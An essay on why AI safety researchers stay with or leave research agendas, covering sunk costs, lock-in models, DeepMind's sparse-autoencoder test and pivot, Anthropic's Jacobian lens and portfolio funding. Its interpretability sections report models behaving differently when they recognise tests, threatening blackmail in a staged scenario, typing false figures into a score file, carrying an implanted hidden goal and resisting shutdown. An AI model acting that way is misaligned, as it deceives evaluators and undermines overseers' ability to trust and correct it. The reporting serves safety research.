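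Learning about sunk costs does not seem to prevent the error. Economics students whose textbook and lectures had covered sunk costs that term did no better than psychology students when asked to choose between two ski trips that clashed. In each group, about a third chose the more expensive trip, although they were told they would probably enjoy the cheaper one more.

Roth and colleagues combined about 100 measurements of the sunk-cost effect. For decisions about whether to keep investing in a project, the average effect was 0.44 standard deviations. If attitudes follow a bell curve, a typical person who has already invested is more eager to continue than about two-thirds of people who have not. The effect was larger when a long time passed between the first investment and the later one, perhaps because people count the time as a further investment. Research agendas run for years, so they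 may be especially prone to it.

However, the results varied widely between studies. In one computer game, players hunting for treasure mostly ignored what they had paid to reach an island when deciding whether to keep digging there. Few studies used real money or experienced professionals, and Roth and colleagues had only three samples of non-students who were familiar with economic decisions. Researchers invest mental effort more than money, and Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) report that direct replications of an apparent sunk-cost effect for mental effort had failed.

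Sunk costs are also only one proposed cause of escalation. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) is a meta-analysis comparing the many causes that had been proposed by then. In a laboratory study of 100 business students, McCain (1986) found that participants first escalated and then cut back, and that they escalated less when they had other investments to choose from. If researchers behave similarly, more of them will leave an agenda after bad news when they can see a credible alternative.

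Dunegan, a management researcher, tested two remedies in a working organisation. He found conditional support for having different people make the initial and later decisions, but none for reducing the risk that the project would fail. A funder could apply this by having someone other than the original grantmaker decide on renewals. This would help only if personal responsibility is part of the problem, and attempts to repeat Staw's experiment leave that in doubt.

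None of these experiments tested AI safety researchers. The results make it plausible that some researchers stay with an agenda because of what they have already invested in it, but they do not show how many do, or that any particular researcher has.

### What changing direction costs scientists

The effects of changing research direction are easier to measure than researchers' motives. In *The pivot penalty in research* (*Nature*, 2025), Ryan Hill and colleagues examined millions of papers and patents. They measured how far researchers had moved by comparing the journals cited in each new paper with those the same researchers had cited before. The further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less impact their new work had. This pivot penalty appeared in nearly every field and had grown over five decades.

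Researchers may change subject because their old work is going badly, in which case the move did not cause their weaker papers. Hill and colleagues therefore also looked at outside events, such as the Covid-19 pandemic, that pushed researchers out of an area or drew them into a new one, and still found a substantial penalty. The penalty is to a paper's impact, however, and a rarely cited paper may still help to solve a neglected problem.

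Money can persuade scientists to change direction. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers estimated how much it takes by studying how scientists responded when the US National Institutes of Health held funding competitions on topics it had chosen. He found that even a small change in direction required a substantial amount. But the competitions also seemed to attract more productive scientists, which may have more than made up for the extra expense. The fact that redirecting researchers is expensive therefore does not show that it is a waste of money.

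Hiring newcomers does not avoid the problem entirely. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports that applicants to doctoral programmes are penalised for changing discipline, even though they have had little time to build expertise or a reputation. Those who switched and enrolled were less likely to graduate than other students and no more likely to produce exceptional work. So the fresh team in the invented example may also face switching costs if its members come from physics or pure mathematics.

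A recommendation from someone who published in the new discipline seemed to reduce the admissions penalty for changing discipline by about three-quarters. The evidence is only suggestive, but it fits the importance of mentors in AI safety. It also suggests that outsiders will be harder to attract to an agenda with few established researchers, because few people can vouch for newcomers.

Staying with a research direction can also have disadvantages when a field is changing quickly. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) examines scientists' careers before and after the rise of deep learning. It measures persistence by how similar the text of a scientist's new work is to that of their earlier work. Persistent scientists published more throughout the period. After 2013, however, their papers tended to rank lower in citations than those of scientists who moved further from their earlier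 work, and the gap widened over the following decade.

This seems to contradict Hill and colleagues, who found that impact falls as researchers move further from their earlier work. But they averaged over all of science, and most fields are not undergoing a revolution at any given time. The comparison also suffers from selection bias, like other success stories about neural networks, because it leaves out scientists who left their subjects for a fashion that came to nothing. The scientists who moved may also have been more talented or better informed than those who stayed.

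A researcher can still have incentives to stay with her agenda during such a shift. She is likely to publish more papers if she continues, and an employer can count papers long before anyone knows which were influential. She may also look more dependable than a colleague who has changed direction. If hiring committees and grantmakers reward steady output, they make it even harder for researchers to move when the field most needs them to.

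### Shared tools and Arthur's model

A researcher also gives up more by leaving an agenda that many other people work on. A popular agenda has software, datasets, a common vocabulary and reviewers who understand its papers. Research on sparse autoencoders came to have all of these. Each new researcher may add to these resources, which makes the agenda more useful to the next one. Economists call this increasing returns.

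The economist W. Brian Arthur worked out the consequences in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, people arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies, which here can stand for agendas A and B. Each person has a natural preference but also benefits from having more people on the same side. Let m be the number already working on A and n the number on B. A newcomer who naturally prefers A by p units, and gains r units from each person already there, chooses A as long as

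p + r × (m − n) > 0

A newcomer who prefers B by q units, and gains s units from each person there, chooses B as long as

q + s × (n − m) > 0

Once A's lead exceeds q/s, everyone joins A, even people who prefer B, so its lead can only grow. Likewise, everyone joins B once its lead exceeds p/r.

Suppose that p and q are both 10, r and s are both 1, and the two kinds of newcomer are equally common but arrive in random order. At first, newcomers follow their preferences, and the lead drifts up and down by chance. Once one agenda is 11 people ahead, every newcomer joins it. On average, this takes 121 arrivals. If the process started again, the other agenda would be just as likely to win.

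The winner can also be the worse agenda in the long run. In another invented example, everyone has the same preferences. Agenda A is worth 8 units to the first person who joins, and its value to each newcomer rises by 0.05 for every person already there. Agenda B starts at 5 units but improves twice as fast, by 0.1 per person.

| People already on the agenda | Value of joining A | Value of joining B |
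|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 5 |
| 30 | 9.5 | 8 |
| 60 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 | 13 | 15 |

The first person chooses A because it gives her 8 units and B would give her only 5. Each later person also chooses A, which gets slightly better as more people choose it. The hundred-and-first person gets 13 units from A, but she would have got 15 from B if the first hundred had all chosen it. Nobody has made a mistake, because anyone who chose B alone would have got only 5.

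Staying with an agenda because colleagues work on it differs from the sunk-cost error, because the benefits of working alongside them are real and a researcher loses those benefits by leaving. The agenda's value to each researcher fully explains why she stays, but not why the field as a whole does, since the field would do better if enough people switched to another agenda together.

Lock-in may be easier to escape in AI safety than in Arthur's model. Adopters in the model choose only once, whereas researchers can change agendas if they accept what they lose by switching. The benefit of joining a larger agenda may also stop growing as more people join, since the thousandth user of a software library probably adds much less to it than the tenth did. If so, people who prefer the smaller agenda strongly enough will keep choosing it. Some tools are also useful for several agendas. For example,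 software for reading a neural network's internal activations remains useful to someone who stops training sparse autoencoders on them.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis raised a different objection to such accounts. If a better technology is losing only because it has too few users, its owner can profit by subsidising early users until it catches up. Nobody owns a research agenda in that way, but a philanthropic funder can similarly subsidise the first researchers to work on one.

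In the example, a funder who acted before anyone had joined A would have to support 30 people on B before newcomers chose it unprompted. If the funder waited until A had 100 people, it would have to support 80. Acting early is much cheaper, but the funder would have to pick B when it looked worse than A and before anyone had shown that B would improve faster.

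## Sparse autoencoders: a popular premise put to the test

By the end of 2024, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had shared tools and vocabulary, which make an agenda hard to leave. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which had built some of these tools, tested whether SAEs could do a useful task better than a much simpler method. The team found that they could not and moved on to other work.

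### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, its activations, which it updates layer by layer. In Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, the list has 3,584 numbers. Each number tends to respond to many unrelated things, so reading them one at a time explains little. If the premise behind SAEs is right, each concept has its own pattern across all 3,584 numbers, and only a few patterns are active at a time. The model can then store far more concepts than the list has numbers, because patterns that overlap slightly seldom interfere with each other.

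An SAE tries to recover these patterns, which researchers call features. Its encoder works out how strongly each feature is present in the activations x, and its decoder adds the features back together to give an approximation, x̂:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

The SAE learns the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂. ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros, so a feature can be completely off. The list f holds the strength of every feature, and each column of W₂ holds one feature's pattern. Training makes this loss as small as possible:

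loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × S(f)

Here ‖x − x̂‖² is the reconstruction error, and S(f) is a penalty for using many features. The penalty was the sum of the feature strengths in early SAEs, and is the number of active features in a later version from DeepMind. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. DeepMind trained some SAEs for Gemma 2 9B with about 131,000 features, or about 37 for each number in the activations. To find out what a feature stands for, researchers read the passages that activate it most, or ask a language model to read them.

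Nobody has a list of a model's true features to check an SAE's features against, so researchers compared SAEs mainly by reconstruction error and number of active features. Both scores can improve while the features become less useful. One example is what researchers call feature absorption. Suppose a model represents a passage about elephants as an "animal" pattern plus an "elephant" pattern. An SAE with one feature for each pattern needs two active features to reconstruct the passage perfectly. If its elephant feature also includes the animal pattern, it needs only one. This improves its score, but its animal feature now stays off for elephants, so anyone using that feature to detect animals will miss them.

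The average number of active features also doesn't show how often each one is active. Ten features each active on half of all tokens add five to the average, and so do 500 features each active on 1 percent. Very frequent features often have no clear meaning. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, the DeepMind researchers who later tested SAEs, changed the penalty to discourage them. The frequent features largely disappeared, with little increase in reconstruction error, but the team could not tell whether the change had improved the SAE or only split each obscure feature into several others.

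Average interpretability scores can mislead too. As Smith and colleagues pointed out, an SAE could have a huge number of rare features for particular pairs of words, plus a few constantly active ones that accounted for most of the reconstruction. Nearly every feature would be easy to explain, so the average score would be excellent, but the SAE would explain very little of what the model was doing.

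### The build-up of 2023 and 2024

Anthropic started the wave of SAE research in October 2023 with *Towards Monosemanticity*, which used an SAE to separate the activations of a tiny language model into thousands of features, many of which people could name. In 2024 it applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Early that year, Google DeepMind's team reported two main goals: scaling SAEs to larger models and doing basic research on SAEs. The team adopted Anthropic's practice of publishing regular progress updates and tried its latest training techniques. One technique, for reviving features that never activated, worked less well than an older method until DeepMind modified the new one.

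Later in 2024 DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, so other researchers didn't have to train their own. The website Neuronpedia let anyone type in a sentence and see which features it activated. Researchers also built SAEBench, a standard set of tests for comparing SAEs.

Hopes for this work were high. Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, said in the discussion of Smith and colleagues' results that many people had seen SAEs as a step towards "enumerative safety", a plan that relies on a complete and highly accurate account of what a model is computing. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that looking inside models might let people block every attempt to trick the models into misbehaving, and find out what dangerous knowledge the models have.

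### A test against a simple method

Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with something as ambitious as catching a deceptive model, they should already make something new possible. The team looked for a task that had an objective score, mattered to people outside interpretability and seemed likely to favour SAEs, and chose detecting harmful intent in user requests to Gemma 2 9B.

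The simple method was a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each number in the activations by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results. A dense probe, which uses all the activations, has thousands of weights, so it might fit accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. The team expected a probe that used only a few SAE features to be less prone to this and therefore to classify unfamiliar requests more accurately.

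The researchers trained the probes on 4,046 examples and checked them on 1,014 more of the same kind. They then tested them on 3,850 out-of-distribution examples, which came from other datasets and included disguises not in the training data. They scored each probe by the chance that it would rank a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The dense probe scored 1.0 on both in-distribution sets and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution examples.

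A probe on a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Probes on about 20 features fit it and also did well on new examples of the same kind. But they generalised worse than the dense probe to the unfamiliar examples, which was the opposite of what the team had predicted. The gap was usually small, but using an SAE also required a great deal of extra machinery.

The team then checked whether its test had been fair to SAEs. It had trained the original SAEs on ordinary text, so they might have missed features that matter only in conversation. Fine-tuning them on chat data closed about half the gap. Retraining them from scratch worked about as well, and other variations made no clear difference. SAEs also seemed to discard relevant information. On the unfamiliar examples, a probe using an SAE's reconstruction scored 0.048 lower than one using the original activations, and 0.039 lower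 when the SAE had been fine-tuned.

SAEs did help the team prepare its data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless examples responded to question marks. It separated them because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers removed this clue and others like it. Otherwise, the dense probe might have relied on them and generalised worse, so the comparison understates what SAEs contributed. However, Kantamneni and colleagues had found similar dataset flaws without using SAEs, by looking at the texts that a linear probe responded to most strongly.

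### Results from other groups

Kantamneni and colleagues had run a broader version of the same comparison on many datasets. Smith and colleagues report that SAE probes rarely won in that study, and only when many of the labels were wrong or perhaps when there was little data. Wu and colleagues got poor results using SAEs for steering, which means altering a model's activations to change its behaviour in a chosen way. Farrell and colleagues had disappointing results using SAEs to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Apollo Research found that linear probes also beat SAE probes at detecting deception.

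Some results were better. At Anthropic, Bricken and colleagues found that SAEs had a slight advantage in detecting misuse related to biology, provided the classifier could use each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues showed that another simple type of probe could often do as well. Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal, and SAEs helped researchers who did not know the goal discover it. But the researchers also had a dataset that included some obviously suspicious training documents, so part of the task was closer to searching text than to interpreting the model's internals.

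*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) argues that SAEs are good at suggesting explanations researchers had not thought of, but that simpler methods usually work better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. Most of the results above fit this distinction.

### Why the team changed direction

Smith and colleagues did not think their own test alone justified leaving the agenda. They could have blamed the task, since "harmful intent" may be too vague to reduce to a few simpler concepts, or blamed the current generation of SAEs for missing the right features. These auxiliary hypotheses were plausible, and the team took them seriously. But many attempts had now failed, and most of the successes came from niche or contrived settings, so the team no longer expected SAEs to transform interpretability. It reasoned that if SAEs were a big advance,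 it should not have been so hard to find a task where they beat the alternatives. The failures were not completely independent, though, because Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both DeepMind's test and Kantamneni's.

The team announced in 2025 that it would make fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority, while keeping SAEs as one tool among others. It guessed that the field had over-invested in them. It said it might return to this research if somebody made significant progress on SAEs' main defects or if the team found a particularly important and tractable question. In the meantime, it would study how models change during training, models with deliberately implanted deceptive behaviour, and models that reason in writing before they answer.

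In December 2025 Google DeepMind's team drew a broader lesson in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, announcing that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks and would instead judge its work by proxy tasks. A proxy task is an objective task whose result should change researchers' confidence that they are progressing towards the real goal. If success would not raise that confidence, they should pick a different task.

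Its main example was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had scored zero for misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, apparently because it could tell that they were tests. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on a prompt about being in a test with those on a prompt about talking to a real user. When they subtracted the difference from its activations, the model misbehaved about 8 percent of the time. The real goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when they notice a test, and suppressing this behaviour in a current model is a proxy for that. A single pair of prompts was enough to suppress it, and SAEs did no better.

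DeepMind therefore advises researchers to try the simplest methods first, as its team did with the model that resisted being shut down. In curiosity-driven work, it aims to look for signs of progress within two weeks. A researcher who has not found a proxy task by the deadline may extend it once, but should then move on.

The team wrote that it had made "significant tactical errors" in 2024 and that its progress had been much slower than it could have been. It had spent much of the year improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, without knowing how small the reconstruction error had to be before an SAE became useful. Nanda said he did not think he had learned much in the first half of the year. This was not yet lock-in, because the team had little evidence against SAEs to ignore, and the measurements it relied on could hardly have produced any.

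### What made it possible to leave

The team could compare SAEs with linear probes, which take little time and no special equipment to train, so nobody could say that the comparison was impossible or premature. MIRI never had such a baseline for agent foundations. The reviewers who were not impressed by its work in 2016 could not point to a simpler theory that did the same job better.

The researchers also had salaries from Google. No donor had paid them specifically to work on SAEs, and they could stop without finding a new funder. They deny that they changed direction to prove themselves useful to the company, and say that they have a lot of autonomy. A doctoral student halfway through a thesis on SAEs might have fully agreed with their argument and still had good reason to finish the thesis.

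The Google DeepMind team's skills were useful beyond SAEs, which made it easier to change direction. The team lists experience in manipulating a model's activations, investigating odd behaviour and testing hypotheses without a known right answer. It also did not define itself by a method. It wrote that it did not particularly care whether people called it the "Mechanistic Interpretability Team", as long as its work helped advanced AI go well.

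One case can't show which of these conditions mattered most. The exit was also only partial, since DeepMind still released a second Gemma Scope collection in December 2025. But the people who stopped had themselves chosen SAEs and recommended them to others. If personal responsibility reliably made people invest more in a failing project, they should have been among the last to leave.

### Whether the test was fair

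Marks thought that detecting harmful intent was a poor test of SAEs, because even a perfect SAE, which divided a model's activations into exactly the right concepts, might not yield probes that generalised better. He thought the team had instead tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few sensible concepts, and he saw no strong reason to expect that they would. Another critic noted that a linear probe learns directly from the labels and has all the information in the activations, whereas an SAE has lost some of it. The critic proposed testing SAEs on predicting what the model itself would do, such as whether it would refuse a request.

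Nanda replied that the combined evidence had changed his mind, not this one test. He also argued that if people justify SAEs by their practical value, SAEs should help with practical tasks such as detecting harmful intent. Smith and colleagues concede part of Marks's point. With hindsight, they are much less sure that even an ideal SAE should have beaten a linear probe on unfamiliar examples.

Marks guessed that only about 35 percent of interpretability's value lies in finding problems that nobody anticipated. He thought more came from supervising a model's internal computation when no dataset can isolate the part that matters. It may be hard, for instance, to build a dataset that distinguishes a model that gives its own answer from one that gives its prediction of what a person believes. In earlier work, Marks and colleagues had trained a classifier to predict people's professions from their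 biographies, then used SAE features to stop it relying on gender, without any examples labelled by gender. Somebody later found that deleting certain words also worked well. Marks acknowledged that this made him less confident that the method would succeed on harder problems.

If Marks is right, the test is weak evidence about whether SAEs find real features, and the premise could still be true. But the test showed that SAEs were not yet worth the effort for a job that many people had expected them to do well, which was enough to decide where to put staff.

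### Whether the field is giving up on science

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, objected to how the team now chose its projects. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans that might produce results within ten years. He complained that everyone in AI safety seemed "to have given up" on understanding intelligence, although he considered DeepMind's new approach more principled than most of the work he had in mind.

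Rohin Shah, a co-author of DeepMind's SAE test, replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from modest, practical improvements. He wished Ngo would acknowledge that many people believe such improvements can substantially reduce the risk from AI without a deep theory of intelligence. Shah thought that practical methods, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning, could prevent a catastrophe.

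Ngo then separated two complaints he had run together. Some people had stopped trying to make models safer and were mainly producing evidence to persuade politicians. Others were trying to make models safer, but through engineering instead of science. He wanted more research that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and let people know in advance whether it had worked. He thought relying on engineering meant hoping to get lucky and could easily do harm. Agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability were almost the only parts of AI safety that seemed robustly good to him. Shah accepted that any practical project might backfire but thought such projects together reduced risk considerably.

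Others have made versions of Ngo's argument. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* suggests that ambitious interpretability could one day guarantee that an AI reports its beliefs honestly, while pragmatic interpretability may only strengthen existing strategies. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* says that studying how networks work has already brought benefits. For example, the discovery of induction heads, components that continue repeated patterns, led to better designs for a different family of language models.

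DeepMind's team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but its members disagree about how many. They argue that such work already attracts more people than it merits because researchers enjoy it, so an additional researcher should do something more practical. Their argument may be right, but it rests on their impression of the field, and they admit they find it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded.

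SAEs were an attempt at the fundamental understanding that Ngo wants, but practical tests exposed limits that a year of basic research had not. On this point, their history supports Shah more than Ngo. But proxy tasks make it easier to abandon any agenda, which reduces the risk of staying too long and increases the risk of leaving too early. A funder who had judged neural networks in 1975 by their performance on useful tasks would have dropped them.

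Proxy tasks can also become targets. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when it openly writes that it should lie. Such a detector could score perfectly on a benchmark and still fail against a model that deceives strategically. The team responds by repeatedly asking how the proxy could diverge from the goal, and replacing it when it does. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* doubts that this is enough. It argues that interpretability methods need more resources than the methods they compete with on the same metric, so the work that survives will be whatever scored well enough, whether or not it helped anyone understand a model.

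### Prestige as an explanation

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, praised Nanda for changing course openly when most people do so quietly. But he thought the outcome had been entirely foreseeable, and he urged the community to reflect on its "genius worship culture". He singled out its attitude to Chris Olah, the Anthropic co-founder who did more than anyone to establish mechanistic interpretability. Hendrycks had been sceptical for years and had left interpretability out of a list of important safety problems he helped write in 2021.

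The prestige of Olah's team may well have mattered. DeepMind's reports from early 2024 show how closely it followed Anthropic's work, but they are equally consistent with the simpler explanation that Anthropic's results were exciting and other researchers wanted to build on them. Hendrycks also favours a rival approach, and he formed his doubts before SAEs became popular, so he did not predict their particular defects.

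Prestige did not protect SAEs from criticism for long. Most of the damaging results came from people who had worked on SAEs, within about a year and a half of *Towards Monosemanticity*. By contrast, Azoulay and colleagues found that outsiders tended to stay away from a subfield until its star scientist had died. Prestige may have had more effect on how many people started working on SAEs, which would also explain why the field over-invested, but nobody has measured this effect.

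### Work that continued in 2026

Researchers still publish on SAEs, and some of their findings make the old scores look even less reliable. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary SAEs with versions in which part of the network keeps its random starting values. On probes that use five features, the partly random versions did only 3 to 8 percent worse. A decoder allowed to adjust slightly from its random start reconstructed activations about as well as a fully trained one.

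*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports a similar check on six benchmarks. It shuffled an SAE's decoder, so that each feature was active on the same texts as before but was paired with the wrong pattern. Three of the benchmarks gave the damaged SAE essentially the same score as the original because they don't use the decoder, while the other three detected the damage. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that SAEs that perform well do not necessarily find the same features when retrained, which makes it harder to claim that the features are the model's own concepts.

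This is close to Smith and colleagues' recommendation to study the limits of SAEs and find better ways to measure them. Other researchers are still trying to build better SAEs, but they evaluate them on harder tests. For example, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) scores its SAEs on 113 probing tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues. It is a healthy sign when a method's supporters measure progress partly with a test on which it did poorly. Judging whether SAEs still get too many researchers would require figures on new projects and grants.

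Anthropic has continued to pursue ambitious interpretability, but with different tools. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a method called the Jacobian lens. For each layer of a model, they measured how a small change in the activations would alter the final layer, at the same token and at later ones. They averaged the answer over 1,000 prompts to get a table of numbers, J:

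J = average of ∂h(final layer) / ∂h(this layer)

Combining J with the weights that the model uses to select its next word gives one pattern for each token in its vocabulary. The pattern for "spider", for example, makes the model more likely to output "spider" now or later. Researchers can compare a model's activations with these patterns to list the words it is disposed to output, even if it never outputs them.

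Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) tested whether the patterns affect the model's reasoning by swapping one for another. In one example, Claude was asked how many legs a web-spinning animal has, and the word "spider" appeared in the readout before it answered "8". When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered "6". Removing the most active patterns reduced Claude's performance on multi-step reasoning to almost nothing, but it could still write fluently and answer multiple-choice questions.

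Anthropic has also used the lens to audit its models. In a staged scenario that gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a chance to blackmail someone, the words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readout before the model had written anything, and the model behaved well. When the researchers suppressed the patterns behind these words, it sometimes threatened blackmail. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, "manipulation" appeared while the model was typing false figures into a score file. These few well-chosen cases are striking, but they do not show how often the lens would miss a problem or raise a false alarm, and Anthropic calls it an imperfect tool. The lens also finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readouts are mostly meaningless in roughly the first third of the model.

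The Jacobian lens does not need an SAE, but Gurnee and colleagues still describe activations as a sum of a few active features. In Lakatos's terms, they kept the hard core and replaced much of the protective belt. They also made a surprising prediction from their theory. If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, then training it to state ethical principles when interrupted should improve its behaviour when it is left uninterrupted. The training did improve behaviour, and most of the improvement disappeared when they removed the new patterns. Lakatos expected a progressive programme to make successful predictions like this, although other groups have yet to show that this one holds for models outside Anthropic.

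Anthropic's persistence does not look like lock-in, because its researchers knew the case against SAEs and responded by changing methods. Six of the paper's authors, including Gurnee, had given DeepMind feedback on its December post, and another, Subhash Kantamneni, had led one of the damaging studies. The new method has already helped with audits. The larger aim of understanding a whole model is still remote. *AlgZoo*, a collection published in January 2026, consists of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that researchers had yet to interpret. But interpretability can still be worth funding as one safeguard among several, the role Nanda now expects it to play.

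## Portfolio funding: spreading money across premises and judges

Google DeepMind's team cut back its research on sparse autoencoders in 2025, while other groups kept trying to improve them. This kind of disagreement can benefit a field. If everyone works on the most promising premise, the hundredth researcher probably adds little, when she could have been one of the first to work on a rival premise that turns out to be true. Portfolio funding means deliberately funding work on several premises at once, including some that look less likely.

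### Why a field should back less likely premises

In the early 1770s almost every chemist in Europe believed that burning materials gave off a substance called phlogiston. By 1804 Antoine Lavoisier's chemistry had replaced that theory. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagined that every chemist had followed the evidence perfectly. They would all have changed sides on the day the evidence tipped from 51–49 in favour of phlogiston to 51–49 against. Each would have been reasonable, but a ruler who wanted chemistry to reach the truth would have preferred some of them to keep working on the phlogiston theory for a while.

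Suppose, using invented numbers, that a field has 100 units of effort and two rival premises. At most one is true, and the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.3. If x units go to the true premise, the field succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−x/50), so each extra unit helps less than the one before. If n units go to the first premise, the overall chance of success is

0.6 × (1 − e^(−n/50)) + 0.3 × (1 − e^(−(100 − n)/50))

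| Units on the first premise | Units on the second | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.52 |
| 67 | 33 | 0.59 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.57 |
| 0 | 100 | 0.26 |

For problems of this kind, Kitcher derived the best number to put on the first premise:

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

Here N is the total effort, p₁ and p₂ are the two probabilities, and k measures how quickly effort produces results. With N = 100 and k = 1/50, n is 67. A funder does not need to know the probabilities exactly, since an even split does almost as well.

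The same formula shows how a field should respond to evidence against a premise. Suppose a test gives a result that is four times as likely if the first premise is false as if it is true. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the first premise falls from 0.6 to 0.27, and that of the second rises from 0.3 to 0.55. The best split is now 33/67, so about half the people working on the first premise should leave and the rest should stay, even though they now think it is probably false. Finding people still at work on a discredited premise is therefore weak evidence of lock-in.

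Diversity is less valuable in a small field. In this example, a field with fewer than about 35 units of effort should put everything on the favourite. The case for backing long shots has therefore strengthened as AI safety has grown.

Kitcher also considered methods that need a critical mass, where the first few researchers achieve little and progress speeds up only when more join them. If the most promising method would keep benefiting from more researchers until the whole workforce had joined, everyone should work on it. A funder who funds one researcher on each of ten such agendas may leave all ten too small to succeed.

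### When stubbornness helps

Kitcher's ruler can tell scientists what to work on, but the philosopher Kevin Zollman asked what happens when they choose for themselves and learn from each other. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor 2017) explains his 2007 model through the example of doctors choosing between two drugs. The old drug works half the time and the new one works 50.1 percent of the time. The doctors know the old drug's success rate but not whether the new one is slightly better or slightly worse. Each doctor starts with a random opinion of the new drug and prescribes the drug she prefers. She then uses Bayes' rule to update her opinion on her own results and those of the colleagues she hears from.

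If early bad luck persuades every doctor to go back to the old drug, nobody collects more evidence about the new one, and the mistake becomes permanent. Bad luck is common when the drugs are so similar. If a doctor gives the new drug to 1,000 patients, there is a 46 percent chance that it will work for fewer than 500 of them.

When every doctor sees every result, a run of bad luck with a new drug can discourage all of them at once. If each hears only from her two neighbours in a ring, some will probably keep using the drug long enough to show that it is better. Zollman found that groups with fewer connections took longer to agree but were more often right. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, Zollman (2009) found that strong initial opinions can have the same benefit. But when he combined strong opinions with limited communication, the groups never reached agreement.

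Rosenstock and colleagues reran the 2007 model with success rates for the new drug between 50.1 and 70 percent and with groups of 4 to 100 people. Limiting communication helped only when there were few researchers, they collected little data at a time, and the two drugs were almost equally good. Otherwise it only slowed everyone down. If the new drug worked 55 percent of the time, fewer than one in a thousand trials of 1,000 patients would make it look worse than the old one.

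Agent foundations is closer to the narrow range in which stubbornness helps, because it has few researchers and little evidence that could distinguish it from its rivals. Research on SAEs is further from that range, because researchers could compare SAEs with linear probes on thousands of examples, and ignoring each other's results would mostly have delayed the conclusion. Both placements are rough, since neither agenda has a fixed success rate that researchers could sample.

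Stubbornness can also keep a premise alive for too long. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* (2023) warns that anything that preserves diversity can do harm if it stops a community from agreeing quickly on a successful theory. *Let's not agree to disagree* (2019) argues that science can get the benefits of stubbornness by less harmful methods. Funding is an obvious candidate, because a researcher can accept money to explore a premise that she thinks is probably wrong. She does not have to ignore the evidence against it, and the funder can stop paying her.

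### Different projects or different judges

A single funder could use Kitcher's formula to build a varied portfolio, but the portfolio would depend on that funder's estimates. In the example, suppose the funder thinks the second premise has a 3 percent chance of being true, when the right figure is 30 percent. The funder will put all 100 units on the first premise, and the chance of success will be 0.52 instead of 0.59.

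Now suppose the first judge controls only half the money, and a second judge, whose estimates are right, controls the rest. The first judge puts her 50 units on the first premise. The second judge then adds 17 units to the first premise and gives 33 to the second, which restores the best split. The second judge can do this only because she has her own budget and knows what the first judge has funded. She could not repair the opposite error, because money spent on a worthless premise can't be recovered.

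Funding schemes in AI safety combine payers and judges in several ways.

| Scheme | Who pays | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's 2025 call for proposals | Mainly Good Ventures | Coefficient Giving's staff |
| Alignment Project | Governments, companies and philanthropic funders | The UK's AI Security Institute |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), 2025 round | Jaan Tallinn | Twelve recommenders, subject to Tallinn's approval |
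| Manifund regranting | Various donors | Individuals with their own budgets |
| Lightcone Commons | Several funders | Evaluators whom each funder selects, or the funder directly |

In February 2025 Coefficient Giving invited proposals in 21 areas of technical research and expected to spend about $40 million over five months. The areas ranged from interpretability to theory and entirely new ideas for aligning superintelligence. Applicants began with a statement of no more than 300 words, so proposing something odd took little time. But Coefficient Giving wrote the list and its staff picked the winners, so applicants whose premise the staff underrated would have had no other judge to turn to within the scheme, however many areas it covered.

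The Alignment Project has many funders but one main judge, UK AISI, the government institute that runs it. The institute reports that its partners, including OpenAI, have brought the total available to £27 million. The first round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, fewer than 8 percent of the total. The number of institutions suggests that the scheme reached well beyond the usual AI safety groups, though all applicants had to satisfy the same institute.

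### How the S-process works

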